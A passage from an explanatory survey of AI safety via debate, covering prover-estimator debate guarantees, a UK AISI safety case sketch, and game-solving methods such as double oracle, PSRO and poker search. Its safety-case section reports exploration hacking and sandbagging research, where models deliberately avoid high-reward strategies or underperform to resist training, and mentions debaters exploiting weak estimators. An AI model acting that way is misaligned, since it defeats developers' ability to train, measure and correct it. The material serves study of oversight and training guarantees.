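The guarantee covers questions with two properties. A question is *provable* if Alice has an available strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim that could come up. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\delta$, however the errors are correlated. ρ is the sensitivity described earlier, about 4 when two-thirds of papers support a claim. If an argument has $q$ steps and all must hold, ρ is $q$, so a 100-step proof has a ρ of 100. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to the error in the main theorem.

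Stability protects an honest Alice from a Bob who spreads his errors thinly across subclaims. The stakes of the bets grow by a factor of ρ at each level. Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob's probability for a claim is off by 0.4. Either his probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with his probability for the claim, and Alice's bet earns her the difference, or at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more. At four times the stakes, an error of 0.1 loses Bob as much as the original error of 0.4, so he cannot reduce his loss by postponing it.

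The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads. She commits to the strategy that earns her the most, given that Bob will play his best response to it. In an α-approximate equilibrium, Bob's response to any strategy of Alice's earns him within α of the most he could get, and Alice's strategy earns her within α of the most she could get given his responses.

This kind of equilibrium can exist where a Nash equilibrium does not. In the earlier example, Bob's small network could learn only one of two refutations well. If Alice commits to choosing between her two false arguments by a coin toss, Bob's best response is to learn either refutation, and he wins half the time. Alice leads in prover-estimator debate because her honest strategy works against every Bob, while Bob's good strategies depend on which Alice he faces.

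### How accurate training has to be

The main result on equilibria uses ε to set the permitted error rate. It assumes that questions are provable and ρ-stable, with each property failing on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of them, and that Bob has enough computing power. If

$$\alpha<\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

then Alice answers fewer than $5\varepsilon$ of the questions wrongly in every α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium that she leads.

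The proof compares two payoffs. An honest Alice earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average for each provable and stable question, whatever Bob does. If she answers a fraction $\gamma$ of questions wrongly, a good Bob can hold her to about $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}$. Wrong answers therefore cost her something, and near an equilibrium she cannot be giving up much. Working this through gives

$$\gamma\;\le\;2\varepsilon+\varepsilon+2\alpha\rho^{d+1}.$$

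The $2\varepsilon$ allows for questions that are not provable or not stable, the next $\varepsilon$ for the limits on Bob's computing power, and the last term for imperfect training.

If ρ is 4, the depth is 5 and ε is 0.02, then $\rho^{d+1}$ is 4,096, and α must be below about 0.000005 to guarantee an error rate below 10%. Training must therefore bring both players to within five millionths of a payoff unit, where one unit is the stake of the final bet, and each of the two properties may fail on only about one question in 200,000. If α is 0.0001, the bound on the error rate rises to 88%, and at 0.001 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. At a depth of 10, the permitted α falls to about five billionths.

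The requirement is so strict because Alice's reward for a correct answer is only 1/4,096, while she can win or lose nearly a whole unit on her last bet alone. Even measuring her average payoff accurately enough would take a very large number of debates. If her payoff has a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, it takes about 420 million of them to bring the standard error down to five millionths.

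Less accurate training might still produce an honest Alice, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition. But a developer could not then cite the theorem as evidence that she is honest.

### An estimator that exists but that nobody can build

The proof must also show that a good Bob exists who doesn't need vastly more computing power than Alice. It fixes Alice's strategy and starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. It then searches for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers on average. If one exists, the proof adjusts Bob's probabilities to make that test less effective and repeats the search.

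This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, and its regret bound limits the number of corrections to roughly $2^q$ divided by the square of the required accuracy. After the last correction, no such test works, so Alice cannot reliably profit from her bets. Bob's final strategy only has to apply the list of corrections, so a circuit of limited size can compute it.

But every correction depends on comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that the algorithm "cannot be run". The short lists of messages in Lipton and Young's theorem have the same drawback.

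"Limited size" is also relative. The proof bounds the size of Bob's circuit by a constant times

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},\qquad \eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question in bits, and each gate may run Alice's strategy once. With ten subclaims per claim, a 1,000-bit question and the values above, this comes to about $10^{25}$ gates if the constant is 1. The complete tree has only 100,000 claims at the bottom. The bound grows by a factor of $\rho^2$ with each level and the tree by a factor of $q$, so this analysis shows a saving only for deep debates with more than $\rho^2$ subclaims per claim. A trained Bob might manage with far less, but the theorem does not show that he can.

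Training would instead involve rewarding Bob after each debate. This might produce a good Bob without access to the true answers, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. Lechner and colleagues make the same criticism of debate theory in general, most of which is about debaters who already know how the judge decides. For prover-estimator debate, the practical advice is to update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from debates in which his strategy is close to a best response to hers.

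### Does Alice's payoff show whether training has worked?

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. She earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if she is honest and the questions are suitable, and less than that if she often answers wrongly.

The first half of this holds against every Bob, but the second half assumes that he plays close to a best response. Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer, and a gullible Bob assigns it a probability of 1 and accepts all her subclaims. If she declines every bet, she earns 1/4,096, the same as an honest Alice earns against an accurate Bob. She could earn more by betting against his mistakes. Some of the agents in *When Debate Fails* (2026) learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, so something like this can happen in practice.

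A low payoff for Alice is therefore a reliable warning that either she is not playing her honest strategy or too few of the questions have provable and stable arguments. A high payoff is good news only if Bob could not do much better, which a developer has to check by searching for a better strategy for Bob. If the search finds none, it may have been too weak.

### The safety case and its blank boxes

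Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case sketch at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, with prover-estimator debate in mind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an agent that does AI research in an offline data center. The sketch breaks down the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium as follows:

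| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| **Efficient models exist that play an approximate equilibrium** | A proof that Bob needs only polynomially more computing power than Alice |
| **Training has reached a local equilibrium** | Further training brings diminishing returns, and outputs look roughly reasonable |
| **Training can find a global equilibrium in realistic time** | Fast algorithms exist for tabular Stackelberg games |
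| **Exploration hacking is the main thing that could prevent this** | None; the box is blank |
| **The models are not exploration hacking** | Exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to provide |

For the first claim, the proof described above shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Buhl and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms could construct the debaters.

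The evidence for a local equilibrium is also rather thin, since Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs produced good images without being at an equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues themselves call the tabular argument weak. A tabular game has a separate entry for each strategy, and solving it can take time proportional to the size of the table. Debate's table is far too large for this to help. More recent work has the same limitation. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train one model to find comparisons that preference models may be getting wrong, while an opposing model tries to avoid them. They prove that their Stackelberg algorithm converges quickly in the tabular setting, but the proof does not cover their neural network version.

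Debate may also be an unusually hard case. A model can learn from many examples to judge a research plan unpromising without having an argument for that judgment, and turning the intuition into explicit steps might require an enormous tree of subclaims.

In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does. If a debater makes a certain winning argument once in a billion debates, it has only about a 1% chance of making it in ten million training debates. Without that argument, the debater's reward levels off, just as it would at an equilibrium.

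Buhl and colleagues call their belief that this is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch". They have no good evidence against a simpler possibility, that training gets stuck in a local optimum. They also assume that the system is not capable enough to manipulate its own training in more sophisticated ways.

There is now some evidence that exploration hacking is possible. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively. These models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while still performing well on related tasks. Because the researchers trained the models to resist, the result does not show that resistance would arise without such training. But they also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have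 enough information about their training.

One possible check is to sample many arguments from a model the developer already trusts and record the best score. If the debater in training scores lower, it could probably earn more reward than it does. This check can reveal only winning arguments that the trusted model can find. The earlier check, in which Alice is frozen while Bob keeps training, has a similar weakness if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and avoid the same arguments.

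The sketch also has a gap on stability. Buhl and colleagues were not yet sure how to show that small errors would leave the outcome of most debates unchanged, and the theorem allows almost no exceptions.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the agent does and how many bad actions a successful attack would need. The sketch pessimistically assumes that every error is a deliberate step toward sabotage. An agent with a 10% error rate could take about 100 bad actions out of 1,000. Limiting it to one bad action would require an error rate of 0.1%, which makes the permitted α 100 times smaller, or about 50 billionths in the example. The paper concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and UK AISI's alignment team wrote in a forum post about the sketch that they were not confident the gaps could be fixed.

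### What the October 2026 protocol changes

Li and colleagues' protocol, published in October 2026, removes several of these requirements because Bob can follow a fixed recipe. Alice must give a definite answer to every subclaim, and those answers must imply her answer to the main claim. Bob then uses linear programming to assign each subclaim a weight. He minimizes the total weight while ensuring that every set of subclaims that would overturn Alice's conclusion if she had answered them wrongly has a combined weight of at least 1. If the total exceeds ρ, the argument is too sensitive and Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

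If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, it would take 17 errors to overturn the majority. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, so Bob has roughly a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. If Alice instead splits possible factors into ten ranges, a single error overturns her conclusion, so each range gets a weight of 1. The total is 10, which exceeds the limit of 4, and she loses at once.

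Bob doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true, so nobody has to build him from the true answers. An ordinary program could play Bob, so training would only have to improve Alice against a fixed opponent. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions.

This also makes Alice's results much more informative. Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so if Alice answers a fraction $\gamma$ of questions wrongly, then

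$$\gamma\;\le\;\rho^d\times(\text{the fraction of debates she loses}).$$

With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, the error rate is below 10% if Alice loses fewer than about one debate in 10,000. If she lost none of about 31,000 debates on randomly chosen questions, the developer could be 95% confident that her loss rate is that low. This inference does not depend on whether training has converged or Alice has explored enough. If she holds back and gives wrong answers, she loses some debates, and the developer can see those losses.

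The inference depends on human judgments being right at the bottom level and on the test questions resembling those the system will face later. The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so an honest Alice still needs a stable argument and correct answers to all its subclaims.

She also has to learn to give those answers, and a single debate teaches her little. In the example, an honest answer always wins, but a wrong one may win 1,023 times out of 1,024. Repeating each debate makes a wrong answer more likely to lose at least once, but it takes about 3,100 repetitions per question to catch one 95% of the time.

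## Can best-response training cope with huge strategy spaces?

Nobody can list every message a debater might send, but a search or a training run can look for a good reply to a given opponent. Some methods alternate between finding such replies and working out how to mix those found so far. They store only the strategies they have found, so they can run on games whose payoff tables are too large to write down. How close they get to an equilibrium depends on how many best responses they need and how hard each one is to find.

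### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies how to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. Suppose Alice picks the route and Bob hides one camera. The table shows how many seconds the robot spends in view, which Alice wants to minimize and Bob wants to maximize.

| Alice's route | Bob: hall camera | Bob: lobby camera | Bob: stairs camera |
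|---|---|---|---|
| **Hall** | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Lobby** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Stairs** | 3 | 4 | 9 |

An oracle is a procedure that takes an opponent's mixed strategy and returns a best response to it. The double oracle algorithm starts with one strategy for each player, here the hall for both, and adds best responses:

1. Against the hall camera, Alice's best route is the lobby, so the algorithm adds it. Bob's best response to the hall route is the hall camera, which he already has.
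2. Alice now has two routes and takes the lobby. Bob's best response is the lobby camera, so the algorithm adds that.
3. With two strategies each, both players choose the hall with probability 1/3 and the lobby with probability 2/3, and the robot is in view for 2 seconds on average. Taking the stairs would raise Alice's average to 3.7 seconds, and moving the camera to the stairs would lower Bob's to 1.7. Neither player gains from a new strategy, so the algorithm stops.

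The oracles search every strategy, so this is an equilibrium of the full game, even though the algorithm never added the stairs for either player.

Each round also bounds the value of the game. Bob's best response shows the most Alice can lose with her current strategy, and Alice's best response shows the least Bob can win with his. In round 2, these bounds were 3 and 0. The gap between them is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, so a developer with exact oracles would always know how far training still had to go.

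McMahan and colleagues tested double oracle on a floor plan of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements. It took 18 seconds and 30 rounds, while linear programming took almost two and a half hours. Double oracle was fast partly because finding the best route past known sensors is a shortest-path problem, which has fast algorithms.

### Training the best responses

Most complex games have no exact oracle. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with reinforcement learning. In their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each strategy is a trained neural network, and each round has four steps:

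1. Play the saved networks against each other and record the average payoffs in a small table.
2. Use the table to decide how often each player should use each saved network.
3. Freeze those mixtures and train a new network for each player against the opponent's mixture.
4. Save the new networks.

In debate, each new Alice would train against a mixture of past Bobs. A lying Bob and an Alice who can refute him would both stay in the population, which might prevent the cycle that Irving and colleagues described, in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies.

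Lanctot and colleagues found that agents that train only against each other can depend heavily on their training partner. In a game of laser tag, they paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in the random seed. On the smallest map, the combined reward of these pairs was 34% lower than that of agents that had trained together, and on the largest map it was 72% lower. For agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO, the losses were 5.5% and 15%.

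The results in Leduc hold'em, the toy poker game, were weaker. Exploitability fell quickly but then leveled off, and another method, which learns an average strategy for every decision, eventually reached lower exploitability. PSRO picks a whole network at the start of each game, and Lanctot and colleagues suspected that this makes its mixtures less accurate deep in the game tree.

Exploitability can also rise from one round of double oracle to the next. The solution of the restricted game protects Alice only against the strategies already found for Bob, so a new mixture can have a weakness that the old one lacked. Anytime double oracle, developed by Stephen McAleer and colleagues, instead searches for the mixture of Alice's saved strategies that does best against Bob's strongest possible reply. Adding a strategy cannot make the best such mixture worse, so exploitability never rises. However,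 each round is harder, because Bob's best response has to be updated as Alice's mixture changes.

### How many best responses it can take

In practice, tens or hundreds of rounds often produce strong play, even in games with too many strategies to list. But Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the number of rounds needed can be exponential in the size of the game's description.

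In one game, Alice and Bob each write down a number with $k$ binary digits. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The best strategy is to write the largest number allowed. But if the saved numbers only go up to 7, both players choose 7 in the restricted game, and the best response is 8, which earns 2 points while any larger number earns only 1. Double oracle therefore raises the largest saved number by only one each round. With 30 digits and a random start, it needs hundreds of millions of rounds, and the players' exploitability stays at its maximum of 2 until the end.

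The delay in this game arises because a best response only has to beat the opponents found so far, and it may reveal almost nothing about optimal play. The delay does not come from having to mix many strategies, since the equilibrium needs no randomization.

For games described by a full tree of moves, Zhang and Sandholm's bounds hold only with an unlucky start and unlucky choices between equally good options. Some variants of double oracle provably finish on such games in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree, but that is still far too many rounds for a text debate.

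A cleverer way of combining best responses would not avoid the problem. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) proves that any algorithm can need on the order of $\sqrt N$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, even to approximate the value of a zero-sum game with $N$ strategies per player. This holds even when the algorithm can look up individual payoffs and call oracles that instantly return exact best responses.

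The argument uses a game in which each strategy is a place in a landscape with a single peak, and whoever names the higher place wins. If Bob mixes over a few places, the oracle can return the highest place next to any of them, which beats everything he plays. Each oracle call therefore takes Alice only one step uphill. When both players name the peak, the payoff is either 1/4 or 3/4, and an algorithm can't tell which without finding the peak. Earlier work on local search had shown that finding it can take about $\sqrt N$ steps.

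Hazan and Koren also found an algorithm that needs about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ steps, compared with roughly $N$ without an oracle. For the one-message debate, this reduces the number of steps from roughly $10^{4{,}699}$ to about $10^{2{,}350}$, which is still too many to run. The $\sqrt N$ bound applies to running time, although Chen and colleagues, who apply this theory to debate, describe it as a bound on regret.

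### How noise helps

A learner who always picks the strategy with the best record is easy to exploit. *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) gives an example with two options. In the first round, the first option has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1/2. After that, they alternate between losses of 1 and 0, with the first option starting at 1 and the second at 0. The option with the better record is always the one about to have a loss of 1, so the learner loses 1 in every later round, while sticking with either option loses about 1/2 per round on average.

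Their remedy, follow the perturbed leader, gives every strategy a random bonus before comparing the records. Suppose the bonuses come from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\eta$. If a strategy is in the lead, the probability that a loss of $c$ costs it the lead is at most $\eta c$, however narrow the lead may be. Over $T$ rounds, the leader therefore changes at most about $\eta T$ times. The bonuses also make some strategies look better than they are, but the largest of $N$ bonuses is only about $(\ln N)/\eta$. The total regret is therefore at most roughly

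$$\eta T+\frac{\ln N}{\eta},$$

which is $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for the best choice of $\eta$. Regret therefore falls about as fast as with multiplicative weights.

The method calls an oracle only once per round, but the oracle must account for a separate bonus for each of $10^{4{,}699}$ messages. Kalai and Vempala avoid this when each option's loss is a sum of contributions from a short list of features. For example, a road network has an enormous number of routes, but a route's travel time is the sum of the times on its roads, so the method only needs to add noise to each road's time. Nobody knows a similarly short list of features whose contributions add up to a judge's verdict on an argument.

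Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that handles the noise in a single step. Their main algorithm uses Gumbel noise, so choosing the message with the highest noisy total is equivalent to drawing each message with probability proportional to $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is its total past reward. Multiplicative weights uses the same distribution, as does Fortnow and colleagues' algorithm for succinct games, which gets its samples from a subroutine that solves NP problems. If a fast noisy oracle existed for every judge, it could be used to approximate the value of every succinct zero-sum game, and P would equal NP.

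Language model training does aim at something similar, though. Developers often penalize a model for straying from a reference model. Under the usual penalty, the optimal policy draws each message with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{message})\; e^{\text{reward}/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If training against all past opponents found this optimum in every round, with a suitably weakening penalty, the model would in effect be running multiplicative weights with unequal starting weights. The earlier derivation then bounds its regret relative to any given message, with $\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $\ln N$.

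For a message that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts, the logarithm is about 21 instead of 10,820, and regret relative to that message falls to 0.1 within about 8,300 rounds. But real training only approximates the optimum and may never sample a message that rare.

### What low internal regret leaves out

Chen and colleagues' main theorem is about internal regret, which is like swap regret except that the player may replace only one strategy with another. Their algorithm keeps total internal regret to the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. If the hidden constants are 1, bringing average internal regret down to 0.1 in the one-message debate would take about 20 trillion calls to the noisy oracle. Hazan (2023), who helped design the algorithm, said in the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* that it was not yet practical.

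The guarantee is also very weak when $N$ is enormous. Suppose Alice chooses uniformly among all possible messages, almost all of which are gibberish. Each message has probability $1/N$, so replacing any one of them with another could raise her average payoff by at most $1/N$. Her internal regret is therefore at most about $10^{-4{,}699}$, although she has learned nothing. But if one message always wins and the others always lose, her external regret is almost 1.

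The algorithm does not prevent this. In each round, it solves a small linear program to find Alice's strategy. One exact solution gives zero probability to every message involved in the oracle's suggested replacements and spreads the probability evenly over the rest.

Swap regret can be up to $N$ times as large as internal regret. Alice would need about $10^{9{,}404}$ rounds to guarantee an average swap regret of 0.1 through this theorem. The players approach a correlated equilibrium in the limit, but the theorem gives almost no information about how much they could gain by deviating after any feasible number of rounds. In a zero-sum debate they need only low external regret, which the perturbed leader provides directly if the noisy oracle exists.

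### An experiment with noisy debaters

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in an actual debate. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. The debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge either voted or asked the debaters to continue, and gave each answer a probability, which the debaters saw as their reward.

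In the control condition, the models always chose the most likely next token. The researchers compared this with three noisy versions:

- **Reward noise:** each debater saw the judge's probabilities with random errors, which had a standard deviation of 0.2.
- **Sampling:** the debaters chose their tokens at random, at a temperature of 0.8.
- **Combined:** both kinds of noise at once.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in each of the three noisy versions than in the control. Only the combined version's improvement was statistically significant ($p=0.045$ in a one-tailed test), and that version also made the judge more likely to give an answer ($p=0.035$). With three versions and 100 questions, this is weak evidence that noise helps.

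The experiment also differs from the theory in two ways. The debaters did not train, so their regret could not shrink over repeated play. And adding noise to two displayed probabilities is very different from adding an independent bonus to every possible message. The improvement might only mean that GPT-3.5 argues better when it varies its wording.

### Can a language model serve as the oracle?

Finding even one best response can be intractable. If the judge accepts only a reply that solves a logical puzzle, Bob's search for a winning reply is NP-hard even when Alice's message is fixed. Finding a best response over many turns against an opponent with private notes can be PSPACE-complete. A trained model is therefore at best an approximate best-response oracle.

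Double oracle tolerates small errors well. If each oracle comes within $\delta$ of a best response, each bound on the value is off by at most $\delta$, so the players' combined exploitability is at most $2\delta$ more than the measured gap. But a developer who trains the oracles with reinforcement learning does not know what $\delta$ is. If an oracle misses every winning reply, the algorithm stops, just as it would at an equilibrium.

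Follow the perturbed leader can fail much more badly. *Paper 1 Quiz* (2008), from a university course, gives an example, shown here with 99 strategies and 100 equal periods. Every strategy loses 1 per round in the first period. In each later period only one strategy does, a different one each time. Suppose the oracle always returns a strategy that is about to lose 1. That strategy's total loss so far is never more than twice the leader's, so the oracle is accurate to within a factor of two. Yet the learner loses 1 in every round, while any fixed strategy does so in only 2% of rounds.

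This oracle makes the worst possible error every time, which would be very unlikely by chance. But a debater's errors may be related to what comes next, because training rewards the opponent for exploiting mistakes the debater keeps making.

The quality of the oracle clearly matters in experiments. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replaced PSRO's reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes each new strategy as a readable program. They tested the resulting mixtures in 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em against a player using a near-exact equilibrium strategy for single hands:

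| How PSRO found best responses | Average loss per match |
|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | 58.4 |
| **Language model, one attempt** | 19.6 |
| **Language model, revising losing programs** | 9.8 |
| **Language model with evolutionary search** | 4.4 |

The equilibrium player does not adapt to its opponent's weaknesses, so an attacker trained for the purpose might win considerably more.

Hennes and colleagues also found that the model needs information about its opponents. They tested its programs against 43 entries from old competitions in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. When the model wrote programs without information about the opponents in its population, they lost an average of 614 points in their worst matchup, compared with 25 for the version with evolutionary search. Showing the model only the opponents in the current mixture sometimes made its programs too specialized,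 because the mixture often consisted almost entirely of the latest program. Including the top five opponents generally worked better.

Developers have also begun to use self-play for safety training. In 2025, Mickel Liu and colleagues trained one language model both to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and to respond safely to such prompts. The resulting model was more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. They also proved that at a Nash equilibrium the model would respond safely to every prompt, but this guarantee, like those for debate, depends on training reaching that equilibrium.

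Ian Gemp and colleagues applied PSRO to dialogue more directly in 2024. They modeled negotiations and debates as games in which a strategy is a written instruction to a language model, and used game solvers to choose the instructions. This makes the game small enough to solve, but an opponent who is not limited to the simplified game may be able to exploit the solution, as with the buckets in poker.

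## Can search during play replace solving the game in advance?

A player only has to choose a move in the position they have reached. Chess programs have long relied on this by examining the available moves at each turn, choosing one, and starting again from the next position, so they never need a strategy for the whole game. The same approach is worth trying in debate, which is also far too large to solve in advance because four messages allow about $10^{18{,}796}$ exchanges.

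### Search when nothing is hidden

If both players can see everything, each position has a single value, which is the result of optimal play from there. Most games last too long for a program to search to the end, so it looks some moves ahead and uses a learned function to estimate the values of the positions where it stops. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned to estimate these values and predict which moves are worth examining by playing against itself. Starting from the rules alone, it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

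Suppose every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true value. Backward induction takes maximums and minimums of these estimates, which cannot increase the largest error, so the program's value for each move is also within $\delta$. The program may overrate one move by $\delta$ and underrate a better one by $\delta$, so each choice loses at most $2\delta$. Over $n$ moves, it loses at most $2n\delta$.

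If estimates of the chance of winning are off by up to one percentage point, a chess player who makes 40 moves could lose 80 points, so the bound guarantees very little. The bound is tighter for short debates, since a debater who writes two messages could lose at most four points. But it requires that no estimate is ever off by more than a point. A small average error isn't enough, because search favors the positions that the function overrates.

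### Why hidden information breaks this method

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game to show what goes wrong when a player has private information. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. She can sell the coin, which earns her 0.50 if it is heads and −0.50 if it is tails. If she plays instead, Bob guesses how it landed. Alice gains 1 if he guesses wrong and loses 1 if he guesses right. Bob can also forfeit, which gives Alice 1 and is never a good idea.

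Bob's optimal strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Alice then earns an average of 0.50 by playing with heads and −0.50 by playing with tails. Selling earns her the same amounts, so she averages zero overall whatever she does. If the two selling prices were swapped, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the subgame that starts when Alice plays would be unchanged. Bob therefore can't work out how to guess by looking only at that subgame.

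Suppose Bob has a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and tries to improve on it after Alice chooses to play. In the blueprint, Alice plays 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails. Bob calculates that the coin is heads with probability $0.75/(0.75+0.5)=60\%$, so his best response is to guess heads every time. This method is called unsafe subgame solving, and Alice can exploit it by selling when the coin is heads and playing when it is tails, which earns her 0.75 on average.

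A better blueprint might not help. At equilibrium, Alice plays heads and tails equally often, so both guesses look equally good to Bob, and a tiny rounding error can make him always guess the same side.

### How alternative payoffs make it safe

Safe subgame solving does not assume that Alice followed the blueprint. It gives her an imaginary option, before Bob guesses, to take an alternative payoff instead of continuing. For each side of the coin, that payoff equals the most she could have earned by playing against Bob's blueprint. In Brown and Sandholm's example, Bob's blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, so the alternative payoffs are 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails.

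If Bob now guesses heads with probability $h$ and never forfeits, Alice earns $1-2h$ by playing with heads and $2h-1$ by playing with tails. She has no reason to refuse the alternative payoffs if

$$1-2h\le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2h-1\le 0.5 ,$$

so $h$ must be between 50% and 75%. Always guessing heads fails the second condition, because Alice would enter with tails and earn 1. One version of the method, called Maxmargin, chooses the $h$ that satisfies both conditions by the widest possible margin. The game's value is zero, so the last column below is Bob's exploitability.

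| Bob's method | How often he guesses heads | Most Alice can average |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal play** | 25% | 0 |
| **Safe solving (Maxmargin)** | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| **Blueprint** | 50%, and forfeits 25% | 0.50 |
| **Unsafe solving** | 100% | 0.75 |

Safe solving can't make Bob more exploitable than his blueprint, but it falls short of optimal play here because the alternative payoffs come from a poor blueprint. If they were what Alice would earn against an optimal Bob, 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails, only the optimal 25% would satisfy both conditions. Brown and Sandholm also tried estimating those optimal values. If each estimate is within $\Delta$ of the true value, Bob's exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest he could reach by changing only his play in the subgames. But bad estimates can leave him more exploitable than the blueprint would.

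They measured exploitability in a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. With a coarse blueprint, unsafe solving lowered exploitability from 165 to 38, while a provably safe method lowered it only to 72. But with a finer blueprint, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the safe method lowered it to 19. Unsafe solving did well in most of their tests, so a developer who could not measure exploitability might never notice the case where it made play worse.

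### Programs that beat human experts

A poker position has no single value, because what a hand is worth depends on what each player believes about the other's cards. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, trained a network that takes the probability of every possible hand for both players and estimates what each hand is worth. DeepStack re-solves the game at every turn, looking up to four actions ahead. If the network's error is below $\varepsilon$ and each search runs $T$ iterations of counterfactual regret minimization, exploitability is below

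$$k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. To play at human speed on one graphics card, however, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes besides going all-in, which voids the theorem. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, reports that it won 49 big blinds per 100 hands against professionals. A player who folded every hand would lose 75.

Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, computed a blueprint strategy for a simplified game in advance and searched from the third betting round on. When an opponent bet an amount that was missing from the simplified game, Libratus solved a new subgame that included it. In a smaller test game, this approach had an exploitability of 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 1,465 for treating the bet as a similar one from the simplified game.

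*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, which uses search during training as well as in play. ReBeL stops each search at a random iteration, and Brown and colleagues proved that its play is then close to an equilibrium on average if its value network is accurate. They also pointed out that all earlier search-based programs for imperfect-information games had used unsafe search at least in part. *Student of Games* (2021) presents a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard, with a proof that it converges to perfect play as computing power and network capacity grow. A developer cannot use such a proof to determine how close a particular network has come to perfect play.

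DeepStack and ReBeL track every hand a player might hold, which is practical for the 1,326 hands in hold'em. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, which is too many to track. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that DeepMind left search out of its Stratego program for this reason. Two programs from 2025 search such games by considering only a sample of the possibilities.

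*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game. On each turn, it lists every position consistent with what it has seen (about 17,000 on average), samples a few hundred of them, and solves a small game that starts from those. It runs on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. To keep the small game manageable, it leaves out positions that could matter in theory, so its search has no worst-case guarantee.

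*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. Its training took a week on 16 H100 chips and cost less than $8,000. During play, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos simulates 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves each and adjusts its move probabilities as if it were taking one more training step.

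| Program | Result against human experts | Evidence about exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepStack** | Beat 11 poker professionals over 44,000 hands | A theorem that its short list of bets voids |
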